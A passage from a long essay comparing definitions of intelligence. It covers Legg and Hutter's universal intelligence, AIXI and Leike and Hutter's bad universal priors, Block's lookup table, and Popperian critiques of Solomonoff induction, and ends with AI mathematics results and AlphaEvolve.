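The theorems average over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern, and there is no reason to think that people or animals face a typical sample of them. The theorems therefore don't support some critics' inference that general intelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing could optimise well in every possible universe, and regards human intelligence as general across the fairly simple processes of an orderly universe.

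The theorems imply that neither natural selection nor engineering has an advantage over blind search unless the world has some structure that suits it. For natural selection, the most important structure is that similar organisms tend to have similar chances of survival. The theorems don't show that natural selection is as good as engineering in the actual world. A definition that requires success in many domains therefore has to specify which domains matter and by how much.

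### Goals in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, specify this with Solomonoff's weights. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and other experts, and summarised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ.

The agent π (pi) is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The sum Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

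Suppose only three environments existed, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, about 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all the others.

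Legg and Hutter consider a very simple learner more intelligent than Deep Blue because the learner can pick up simple regularities almost anywhere. It keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This is trial and error in the world, much like the behaviour of Thorndike's cats.

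The simple learner fails when it must give up a small reward now to get a larger one later. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step and receives a large reward. Over two steps, climbing yields about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest, apart from occasional random climbs. An agent that adds up the rewards it expects over the next two steps will climb. It scores higher because it uses a model to compare possible futures before it acts.

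AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every computable environment that fits its history, using Solomonoff's weights, and every course that future events could take. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ, provided that AIXI uses the same universal machine as the measure. Solomonoff induction supplies AIXI's predictions, but a predictor alone has no policy for earning rewards. Legg and Hutter remark that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". A predictor made to announce the more likely symbol would do well wherever correct guesses earn rewards, but it would have no mechanism for choosing to climb the slide.

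The score depends on expected rewards, so luck in one environment has little effect on it. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to a series of $10 notes and pays out whenever the player answers "yes". An intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. But the player doesn't know that in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes". A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive, but would do worse in most other games.

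### Why computing costs nothing in this measure

Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If computing power is unavoidably limited, they see no need to mention the limit. If it isn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as a key goal for AI research, but not as part of intelligence itself.

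The rat is a good example, but the first half of the argument is weaker. If limits on computing are unavoidable, the agent at the top of their scale cannot exist, and a definition confined to possible agents would rank a different agent first. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) reports changing the definition to make it more realistic, so that intelligence depends on how efficiently a system uses its resources to earn rewards.

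In Legg and Hutter's set-up, exhaustive search counts against an agent only when the agent searches by acting in the world. The agent and the environment take turns, so the agent can compute for as long as it needs between actions without losing rewards. But while it tries useless actions, it may miss rewards that it would otherwise have earned, so a fast learner scores higher.

It is harder to tell whether natural selection meets the definition, because it is unclear what its rewards would be. Goertzel quotes Matt Mahoney, who names evolution, humanity and the internet as systems that already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney doubts that any of them, "except maybe evolution", is a reward-seeking learner, or that their intelligence has to do with prediction. If Mahoney is right, the definition leaves out some very capable systems, which someone who thinks that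 only agents can be intelligent will see as an advantage.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

K(μ) depends on the choice of universal machine, so Υ does too. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be arbitrarily large if the choice of machine is unrestricted.

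Their simplest example is an environment with two buttons. An agent that presses the left button first receives the maximum reward forever, and one that presses the right button first never receives any. At least one universal machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that weighting, every agent scores above 0.999 if it starts with the left button and below 0.001 if it starts with the right. A device that can only press left would therefore beat any version of AIXI that starts with the right button.

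One can also keep an ordinary measure and give AIXI a bad machine. For any routine that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the routine but permanently cuts off all rewards if it ever departs. If the machine gives this environment 100 times the weight of all the ordinary ones together, AIXI will follow the routine as long as it expects to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward that way. It never learns that departing would not cut off its rewards, because it could learn this only by departing. With a badly chosen routine, its score on the ordinary measure can be as close as one likes to the lowest possible.

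A strange machine harms a Solomonoff predictor less than it harms AIXI, because the predictor's data keep arriving whatever it forecasts. The sunrise machine's predictor is wrong a million times but eventually recovers. AIXI on its bad machine may never recover, because its prior determines its actions, which affect the data it gets. For the same reason, AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem for prediction. Requiring the machine to imitate an ordinary one with a short program doesn't help much, since by Leike and Hutter's calculation the bad machine in this example needs only seven extra bits to do so.

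Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter conclude in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI gets the top score only on its own universal Turing machine, and any agent that a program can carry out, even one that does nothing, scores close to the top on some machine.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, sees the same problem in every claim about intelligent software, because a program's behaviour depends on the hardware or interpreter that runs it, just as AIXI's depends on its universal machine. Bennett compares a software mind in a hardware body to Descartes' separation of mind and matter, and proposes to treat the agent as part of the physical environment instead. Among the rules that fit a set of examples, the agent should then prefer the one that allows the widest range of behaviour, which need not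 be the one with the shortest description. Bennett proves that no other preference lets the agent learn from fewer examples if all tasks are equally likely, but this holds only for a fixed vocabulary of what the system can represent. The result still depends on the choice of vocabulary, but one can defend that choice by pointing to a particular body or computer, which one cannot do for a universal machine.

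### Learning a skill and having one

Bennett also argues that a system's intelligence depends on how efficiently it adapts to something new, not on how accurately it predicts, because even a lookup table can predict accurately if it has enough examples.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Chollet includes these factors because anyone with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can produce a highly skilled system that generalises to almost nothing else. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

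Deep Blue does badly by this standard because its designers supplied the skill. Exhaustive search does even worse because it acquires no skill, so opening one lock doesn't make it any faster at opening the next. Natural selection acquires many skills but needs an enormous amount of experience for each. The ideal Solomonoff predictor does very well because it makes few mistakes when a short program produces the data. Its endless trials of programs do not count against it, since the definition considers knowledge and experience but not computing.

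*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures intelligence with a "Survival Game", in which a subject keeps giving answers until one is correct, and fewer failures mean higher intelligence. The paper treats a failure count close to that of exhaustive search as infinite, so its standard for having no intelligence at a task is blind enumeration, such as a monkey typing at random until it produces the works of Shakespeare. A subject reaches the highest level if both the mean and the variance of its failure count are finite in this sense, so that it finds answers reliably and not only on average.

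Zhan and colleagues took the idea from evolution, but they treat natural selection as a test of the species. In their game, individuals enter a room one at a time, wrong answers kill them, and the species passes if one survives. Legg and Hutter were wary of this kind of standard, remarking that if animal intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might rank highest.

The Survival Game also doesn't count failures the tester doesn't see, so the thief with the simulated lock would get a perfect score. Zhan and colleagues note that in tasks such as proving theorems, the number of failures corresponds to the amount of computation used, but that is only true if the tester sees every attempt.

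### Right answers from the wrong process

The definitions so far have differed over results and the resources used to achieve them. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that neither is enough to settle whether behaviour is intelligent, because that depends on the processing that produces it. By "intelligent", Block means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

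Block imagines a machine that holds a one-hour conversation by typing. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are always sensible. When a human judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply from it. It would answer as sensibly as a person whatever the judge typed, but Block concludes that it has no intelligence because it only looks up strings.

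Nobody could build the machine. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the list would need at least 10^100 conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter's results show that a table can score that well. A program that stores what AIXI would do over a long enough initial period can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because rewards in the distant future count for very little. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than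 its internal processes. That is hard to reconcile with Block's stipulation that the machine answers as an intelligent person would.

A definition based on efficiency can agree with Block that the lookup table is not intelligent without examining how it processes information, because the table is extremely inefficient. But Block's objection would remain even if storage were unlimited. His argument rules out only retrieving answers from a list. He accepts that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be as intelligent as humans, so a process is not disqualified for being unfamiliar.

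That does not rule out trial and error. Someone could have compiled the list by generating every possible string of characters and keeping those that a human judge found sensible. The exhaustive search would then have finished before the conversation began, and any intelligence involved would have been in the judge's decisions. Deep Blue, by contrast, was still comparing moves during the game. Someone who accepts Block's argument would have to examine how Deep Blue compared them, not just whether it won, before deciding whether it was intelligent.

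### The four cases compared

Exhaustive search inside a computation counts as intelligent under definitions that consider only results, but not under those that also consider how much computing it uses. Natural selection divides the definitions differently, because it produces excellent results in many domains while using resources almost entirely in the physical world rather than in computation.

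| Definition | Natural selection | Exhaustive search | Deep Blue | Ideal Solomonoff predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: optimisation power | High | Highest possible, if it finishes | High, at chess | None until someone acts on its forecasts |
| Yudkowsky: efficient optimisation across domains | Broad but very inefficient | Close to zero | Low, because it has one domain | Zero, because its computing never ends |
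| Newell and Simon: control of search | Some, since it builds on past results | None | Some | Outside the account |
| Legg and Hutter: expected reward across environments | Unclear, because it has no obvious reward | Low in the world, no penalty inside a computation | Very low | High where correct guesses earn rewards, but it cannot plan |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Low, because it needs vast experience | None | Low, because its designers supplied the skill | Very high |
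| Zhan and colleagues: few failures before success | It sets the test | None, unless the failures are hidden | Depends on the task | High when a short program produces the data |
| Block: the right kind of processing | Results do not settle it | Results do not settle it | Winning does not settle it | Accuracy does not settle it |

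## Can trial and error create explanations?

Block's argument does not establish which processes count as thought. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave trial and error a very large role in thought, holding that all knowledge grows by guessing and removing mistakes, in animals as well as in scientists. Yet his followers are among the sharpest critics of Solomonoff induction, and many deny that today's AI systems think. They accept trial and error but object to searches whose goal someone has fixed in advance.

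### From the amoeba to Einstein

Popper described the growth of knowledge as a repeating cycle. Someone guesses a solution to a problem, tests and arguments remove errors from the guess, and what survives raises a new problem. He rejected induction, the inference from observed cases to a general law. In his view, observations can contradict a theory but can never make it more probable, and theories start as guesses that nobody could have derived from the data.

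In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Karl Popper wrote that the cycle of trial and error is the same from the amoeba to Einstein, except that "the amoeba dislikes to err while Einstein is intrigued by it". Einstein looked for his own mistakes, and said that general relativity would be untenable if strong gravity did not shift light towards the red end of the spectrum. An amoeba may die if it swims the wrong way, but a scientist who has written a theory down can abandon it if it proves wrong.

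This resembles the difference between trials in the world and trials in a model, but criticism can do more than a simulation. The thief with the simulated lock tests every combination against one fixed standard, whether the lock opens. Einstein's critics could also ask whether his theory contradicted another good theory, whether an experiment had measured the right thing, or whether he was working on the wrong problem.

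The American psychologist Donald Campbell turned this into a theory of creative thought in a 1960 paper. He argued that every gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to keep the ones selected. He called the process "blind variation and selective retention". He meant "blind" in the sense that a thinker who goes beyond what is already known can't tell which guess will succeed, so being right doesn't make a guess more likely to come up. He did not mean that all possibilities are equally likely.

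Most thinking doesn't look like blind trial and error. Campbell argued that earlier trials produced the shortcuts people use, and that the shortcuts contain trials of their own. Someone looking for the door of a room can explore by eye, which takes less effort than bumping into the walls, and eyes came from natural selection. By this account, guided search is still blind wherever the searcher's knowledge can't narrow the options further. A thief who tries birthdays first on a combination lock knows something about lock owners, but has no idea which of the 366 dates to try first.

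Campbell also cited creative people's reports. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, unable to sleep after drinking black coffee, felt ideas rising in crowds and colliding until pairs of them locked together. Campbell added that thinking is enormously wasteful, because few thoughts become conscious, fewer are published, and the next generation uses only a small part of those.

The reports are weak evidence, because people cannot tell by introspection whether their unconscious combinations were blind. The theory is also hard to test. If a thinker's guesses are better than chance, Campbell can attribute the difference to earlier knowledge, and if no trials are visible, he can suppose that they were unconscious. He could explain Sultan's use of the rods that way as easily as Köhler explained it by insight.

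### Why predicting isn't explaining

Deutsch accepts Popper's cycle and adds an account of what it should produce. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that science aims at good explanations, which describe what exists and how it behaves, and which are hard to vary without ruining them. His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. One could replace the gods, the grief or the underworld with almost anything else, and the story would account for winter just as well. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. This implies that Australia has summer in December, and nobody can remove that consequence without giving up the rest of the explanation.

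In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but not explain why or how to prevent it. Deutsch points out that the physical world is already such an oracle, since anyone can find out the result of an experiment by performing it, so the imagined oracle would only save the cost of the experiments.

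That saving could be huge. Engineers could submit a million designs to the oracle and build one that survives, which would be trial and error inside a perfect model. But their success would depend on what the oracle reported. If it reported only "explodes" or "flies", they would be like the thief whose lock gives no clicks. If it reported the pressure in every pipe, they could see where each design failed and start guessing why. Deutsch is right that they would still need the guesses, but a detailed enough prediction gives a search for them much more information.

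In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch applies the point to learning. Suppose a child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this usefully, the child must guess what each action is for. Deutsch says that Bayesian updating can at best choose among guesses the child already has, and cannot supply a new one. He thinks people use conjecture and criticism to learn language from one another, as well as to do science.

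He also thinks that this ability cannot exist in a partial form that could later reach a limit. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 forum post by a follower of Popper's philosophy, states the belief that humans can create any knowledge that it is possible to create. Deutsch supports this idea with the theory of computation. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so a human brain could think whatever an artificial mind could, given enough time and memory.

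The argument gives a good reason to doubt that there are thoughts people can never have. It gives weaker support to the claim that the ability to explain is all-or-nothing. An ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense, but on Deutsch's view it explains nothing, so the difference between a laptop and a person must lie in the program. Nobody has shown that a program can't have the ability to explain in some degree.

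### A search with no fixed goal

Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search in a space of ideas far too large to explore exhaustively, but he writes that "there is no predetermined objective of this search". People create their objectives along the way and change them as they learn.

Deutsch's contrasting example is chess programs. Since Alan Turing's first design in 1948, he says, every improvement has come from narrowing the program's search to lines of play that are likely to lead to checkmate. This is close to what Newell and Simon called intelligence. Deutsch considers it a good way to build a chess program but not a mind. A chess program plays well because its designers have excluded ideas that a person could have in the middle of a game, such as playing the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or inventing a new game.

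Natural selection has no predetermined objective either, and Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning. He considers evolving artificial minds from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He objects that this would cause vast suffering and might produce a static culture, but he does not say that it could never work. So by his own account, blind trial and error can create minds that can explain things, even though genes contain no explanations.

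Deutsch requires that the whole space of ideas be open to a thinking program, and that nobody be able to prove in advance what it will never think. These requirements are too easy to meet. A program that prints every possible text in order of length meets both, yet it is no more of a thinker than Block's lookup table. The important requirement is that the program also choose its ideas by its own methods and criteria. He doesn't say how a program could do that, though he writes in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it."

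### Can a program be an explanation?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that programs can contain theories. A program that calculates temperatures from the tilt of the Earth's axis contains the explanation of the seasons, and Solomonoff's mixture M includes that program. Defenders add that the weights favour theories that are hard to vary, because every arbitrary detail makes a program longer and so lowers its weight.

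The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose the myth needs some god to cause the winter, and naming one of 1,024 gods takes ten bits. Each version of the myth then has about a thousandth of the weight of a program that makes the same predictions and names no god. But all 1,024 versions together have the same weight as the program without a god. Only the total matters for prediction, so the method ignores the part of the myth that Deutsch objects to rather than rejecting the myth.

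A harder test is a rival that has no arbitrary story in it at all. Imagine a program that stores the yearly temperature curve of each city, at 200 bits a city. A program with a round, tilted Earth might take 2,000 bits, plus 20 for each city's latitude:

| Cities in the data | Stored curves | Tilted Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 2,020 bits |
| 11 | 2,200 bits | 2,220 bits |
| 12 | 2,400 bits | 2,240 bits |
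| 100 | 20,000 bits | 4,000 bits |

With data from one city, the method overwhelmingly favours the stored curve, which explains nothing. It starts to favour the tilted Earth at the twelfth city, and by the hundredth it favours that explanation by a factor of 2^16,000. The program lengths used here are invented, but the pattern is general. Short programs tend to be explanatory when the data are varied enough for one mechanism to replace many separate records. Data about a narrow subject may never be that varied.

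The example also shows that being hard to vary is not enough to make something a good explanation. Changing any digit of a stored curve spoils its fit to the data, so the curve is as hard to vary as anything could be. Deutsch would answer that the curve isn't an explanation at all, because it doesn't describe what causes the temperatures. He therefore needs a separate account of what makes something an explanation, whereas a preference for shorter descriptions already helps rule out the stored curve.

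The tilted-Earth program could help someone understand the seasons because it contains a number for the tilt. A reader can set that number to zero, run the program and find that the seasons disappear. The stored curves contain no such number. But Solomonoff induction doesn't analyse its programs or change them to see what would happen. It only adds up their weighted predictions, and the program with the most weight might be so compressed that no person could find the tilt in it. At most, its programs can contain explanations that something else would have to extract.

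Length can also help to choose between theories that make the same predictions. Deutsch and Yudkowsky both believe that quantum mechanics describes many branching worlds, and both reject the view that all branches but one disappear on measurement. Deutsch argues that only the other branches explain the interference patterns seen in experiments. Yudkowsky argues that the disappearance would need an extra law, which would make the theory longer. His argument, unlike Deutsch's, uses length, which is also how Solomonoff induction weights theories.

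### Do theories have probabilities?

Popper thought science should look for theories that say a lot about the world, not for probable ones, because a theory that says more is less likely to be true. "The planet moves in a circle" says more than "the planet moves in an ellipse", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. The circle claim is simpler and easier to refute, and it can't be more probable than the ellipse claim. Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses seems to contradict this.

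The contradiction disappears when one distinguishes a single hypothesis from a family of them. Suppose a particular circle takes 20 bits to describe, and an ellipse of the same size takes ten more bits to specify how stretched it is. Each stretched ellipse then has 1/1,024 of the circle's weight. All 1,024 of them together weigh as much as the circle, so the whole family, which includes the circle, is twice as probable as the circle alone. The circle is more probable than any particular stretched ellipse but less probable than the family, as Popper's logic requires.

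Deutsch also argues that probability cannot measure what scientists want from a theory. "The sun runs on nuclear fusion" is an explanation, but its negation, "The sun does not run on nuclear fusion", explains nothing. If a theory's merit were a probability and the first statement scored 0.9, the second would have to score 0.1, even though it has no merit as an explanation. This shows that being a good explanation is different from being probable. It doesn't show that theories lack probabilities, and a Bayesian can agree that a probable statement may explain nothing.

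*misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a forum post about one of Deutsch's talks, takes a harsher view. Deutsch remarked that theories have no probabilities, and the post infers that he has not absorbed Solomonoff induction, which it claims would answer many of his objections. A Popperian commenter asked which problems the method was supposed to solve, and listed some from the theory of knowledge, such as how to create new knowledge, correct errors and resolve disagreements. The question is fair, because the theorems concern errors of prediction and barely address most of these problems.

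### Where do the candidates come from?

Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating can't generate guesses does not apply to M, though it does apply to anyone who tries to use the method. Levin search would take about 10^602 steps to find the 2,000-bit program for the seasons, even if the program itself ran in one step. People found the explanation because they already had the ideas of a round Earth and a distant sun, along with some geometry, all of which people had guessed earlier.

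This is Campbell's picture, in which stored results of earlier trials reduce the work needed in later ones. Solomonoff proposed the same thing when he let his machine reuse parts of old solutions. The two sides are closer here than their arguments suggest, because both need something that makes the next guess better than a random one, and neither describes it. The gap is hard to see in the definition of M, which includes every guess without counting the computation required. Popperians call the missing part creativity but don't explain how it works.

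The same disagreement recurred throughout a 2024 debate on *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Shapira defended Bayesian reasoning and Solomonoff induction against Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast influenced by Popper and Deutsch. Neither guest objects to probability itself. Masrani did a PhD in a Bayesian machine-learning laboratory, and Chugg was doing one in statistics and machine learning.

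Shapira described a mind as "a playing field of different hypotheses", which all contribute to each prediction according to their weight. The weights only shift, so nothing in such a mind corresponds to changing one's mind. Shapira also said that Solomonoff induction "does grow its knowledge and grow its predictive confidence". One reader of the transcript objected that the method starts with every possible hypothesis and only narrows them down.

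Both descriptions fit the mathematics. Whether the method's knowledge grows depends on whether knowledge means having the right idea somewhere on a list or being able to pick it out. By the first meaning, a program that prints every possible text would already count as knowing all of science, so the second meaning is more useful. The second meaning supports Shapira's view, but only for a machine that could get through the list.

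When Shapira asked how likely humanity was to die out within a century, the guests refused to give a number. Chugg said asteroids are different because astronomers have counts of them and a physical theory of their orbits, but with nuclear war "we're totally outside the realm of probability as a useful tool". Masrani was willing to say how strongly he believed something, but thought numbers encourage "fallacious comparisons between things that should not be compared". Shapira replied that humanity seemed to be walking on a rickety bridge, and put the chance of collapse above 5 per cent.

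Solomonoff induction can't support Shapira's number, because M's guarantees don't apply to a person's estimate. But Chugg's distinction is one of degree, since statistics about past wars do exist, though they are much poorer than astronomers' data on asteroids. Whether people should put numbers on such questions depends mainly on how well their past estimates have matched events, which neither Popper's logic nor Solomonoff's theorems can settle.

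### A change of mind and the replies to it

Richard Meadows had worried about superintelligent AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book on it around 2016. In 2025 he explained on his blog, Deep Dish, why he had largely stopped, and Deutsch's account of explanation was one of his main reasons. He defines intelligence as solving a broad range of problems, and separates it from agency and from creativity, by which he means creating new explanations. He says ChatGPT is very intelligent but has neither agency nor creativity.

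To show what creativity adds, he quotes the writer Sarah Constantin on repairing a gadget. You try all the usual tricks on autopilot, and none of them work. Then you stop, look at it differently and see that one part goes behind another. Constantin describes this as a switch from brute-force trial and error to something qualitatively different. Popper and Campbell would disagree, because they would count the new way of looking as another trial, made in the head. People do feel a switch, but that feeling is as poor a guide to the process as Sultan's pause was.

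Meadows also concedes, as many of Deutsch's admirers would not, that language models had to work out causes and build models of the world in order to predict the next word, and that denying they understand things would distort the meaning of the word. If so, training for prediction can yield at least part of what an explanation contains. He still expected that people would be needed for leaps to a wholly new theory, because such leaps have no clear rules and no easily checked answers.

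Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* collects the objections. A commenter called Disagreeable Me proposed that creativity is noise plus selection. A language model could produce many wild suggestions, judge them soberly, vary the best ones and repeat. This procedure applies Campbell's theory. Meadows answered that it works if the results are easy to verify, but that otherwise a person with taste must do the selecting.

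Another commenter, thomas_mk, argued that evolution gave humans creativity because it was useful to them, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, could do the same for machines. Meadows replied that this works in games such as Go, where a program can play itself endlessly and every game has a clear winner, while "almost nothing in real life looks like this". That is a good reason to expect the process to take a lot of resources, but not to think it impossible, because evolution produced human creativity using survival and reproduction, a far vaguer signal than the result of a game of Go.

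Chugg, who had Meadows on his podcast, made a better argument. It concerns the theorem that a neural network can approximate any function, which people often cite to argue that some network must be able to do whatever a brain does. Chugg pointed out that the theorem proves only that such a network exists. The network may have to be impossibly large, and nothing guarantees that training will find it. Similarly, the mathematical definition of M doesn't provide a usable predictor.

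Meadows then suggested a test. If Deutsch is right, an AI trained only on music up to the sixteenth century would never invent major and minor keys or the complex fugue, however well a modern AI can imitate Bach. He thought the record of AI systems already supported this, and cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why models with so much knowledge had not connected any of it to make a discovery.

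The test is a good one, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Many composers developed major and minor keys over several generations, so the AI would need a comparable number of attempts and some way to build on them. Deutsch's essay also describes his belief that for hundreds of thousands of years people were fully able to create explanations but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If he is right, a long period without discoveries doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

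By the end Meadows had moved slightly back towards the views of the people he had left. He still thought that any true general intelligence would be able to explain itself to us, but he now believed that a mind that thought much faster than we do could be dangerous anyway. He had also come to hate the word "creativity", since by ordinary standards AI already had it.

### What would count against each view

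*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* points out that calling people universal explainers has empirical consequences. The claim predicts that only people will ever be able to explain things without limit. This prediction is easy to protect from counterexamples, though, because Deutsch would call any machine that could do this a person.

In his 2019 essay, he predicts that nobody will create a thinking machine by giving a program a testable goal and training it until it succeeds. This prediction is harder to protect from refutation, because a machine built that way that produced new and far-reaching explanations would refute it, whatever one called the machine. But he makes it difficult to check by adding that testing may itself be harmful, and that we will know such a mind when we see it. That is an odd position for a follower of Popper, who wanted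 people to state in advance what would refute their theories.

No observation could refute Solomonoff's theorems, but evidence could count against the further claim that good prediction brings explanation with it. An example would be a system that forecasts a wide range of data very well but does no better than chance when asked what would happen if a cause were removed, or how to repair a design that it correctly predicts will fail.

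The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 gives some reason to doubt the Popperian view. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The disproof applied algebraic number theory to a question in elementary geometry, which is the kind of connection that Patel had found missing. Physics World reports that the number theorist Arul Shankar credited current models with "original ingenious ideas", while the mathematician David Bessis was more cautious.

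Deutsch's public response was one word, "Amazing", in a comment under the mathematician Timothy Gowers's post about the result. Shapira came across the comment during *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, a livestream on 22 May. Shapira had already asked Deutsch directly whether the disproof was new knowledge, and Deutsch had not replied. In an earlier debate with Shapira, Deutsch's defender Brett Hall had denied that AI creates new knowledge at all. Deutsch could have written "Amazing" whether or not he agreed with Hall, so the comment is little evidence of whether he changed his mind.

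He could reply that the search resembles chess, because a mathematical conjecture sets the goal in advance and a proof or a counterexample either works or doesn't. But that argument would also apply to the human mathematicians who spent years on the same conjecture with the same fixed goal, and nobody doubts that they were thinking. Most of them tried to prove it, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, so looking for a counterexample was itself a choice of direction. The article, which predates the autumn's larger results, notes that no AI proof had yet needed an extensive new theory, but it still counts choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity.

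The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November raised the question of explanation more directly. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have not given them insight. This is close to Deutsch's distinction between an oracle and an explanation, though they don't present it as a Popperian argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that the proof runs to 250,000 pages, took months of guidance from a gifted mathematician and had yielded no general lessons about how to do mathematics. However, he wrote that only two days after the announcement, which left very little time to learn anything from a proof of that length.

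The objection is much stronger for the Riemann proof than for the Erdős result. Mathematicians could state the central idea of the Erdős result in a sentence and discuss it in a paper of their own within days. The objection also confuses whether a proof gives people insight with whether the machine found an explanation. Insight depends partly on the people, and a machine could have found an explanation that is too long for anyone to follow.

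Within a week of the Riemann announcement, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be creative, because no AI has ever posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. That criticism is fair to anyone who had previously asked only that AI solve hard problems, but Deutsch had already set this standard in 2019, when he wrote that thinkers create their own objectives. If a system trained towards a testable objective went on to pose a question that occupied mathematicians for a century, that would be strong evidence against his view.

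## How much of what AI systems achieve comes from trying many candidates?

A system that solves a famous problem may have made a few good guesses or an enormous number of poor ones, and the solution looks the same either way. If every guess has a probability p of success and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of k guesses succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Someone who makes a million guesses with a one-in-a-million chance each will succeed about 63 per cent of the time, as will someone who makes a single guess with a 63 per cent chance. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary either the number of guesses or their quality while keeping the other fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly, but several published since 2025 come close.

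### A language model that proposes mutations

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring program that grades any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, plus a few others as inspiration.
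2. It shows them and their scores to a large language model and asks for changes to the code.
3. It applies the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores promising programs in the database for later rounds.

The database also keeps some programs because they differ from the rest, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the scoring program measuring fitness. But AlphaEvolve's search is guided rather than blind, because the language model was trained on existing code and is given the scores of earlier programs. All the trials take place inside a computation.

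AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method from 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, even for grids of complex numbers. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. Some of the improvements were tiny. In eleven dimensions, for example, it raised the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one from 592 to 593.

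AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It tested candidate rules in a simulator, and measurements after Google adopted the rule agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve had helped to cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30 per cent.

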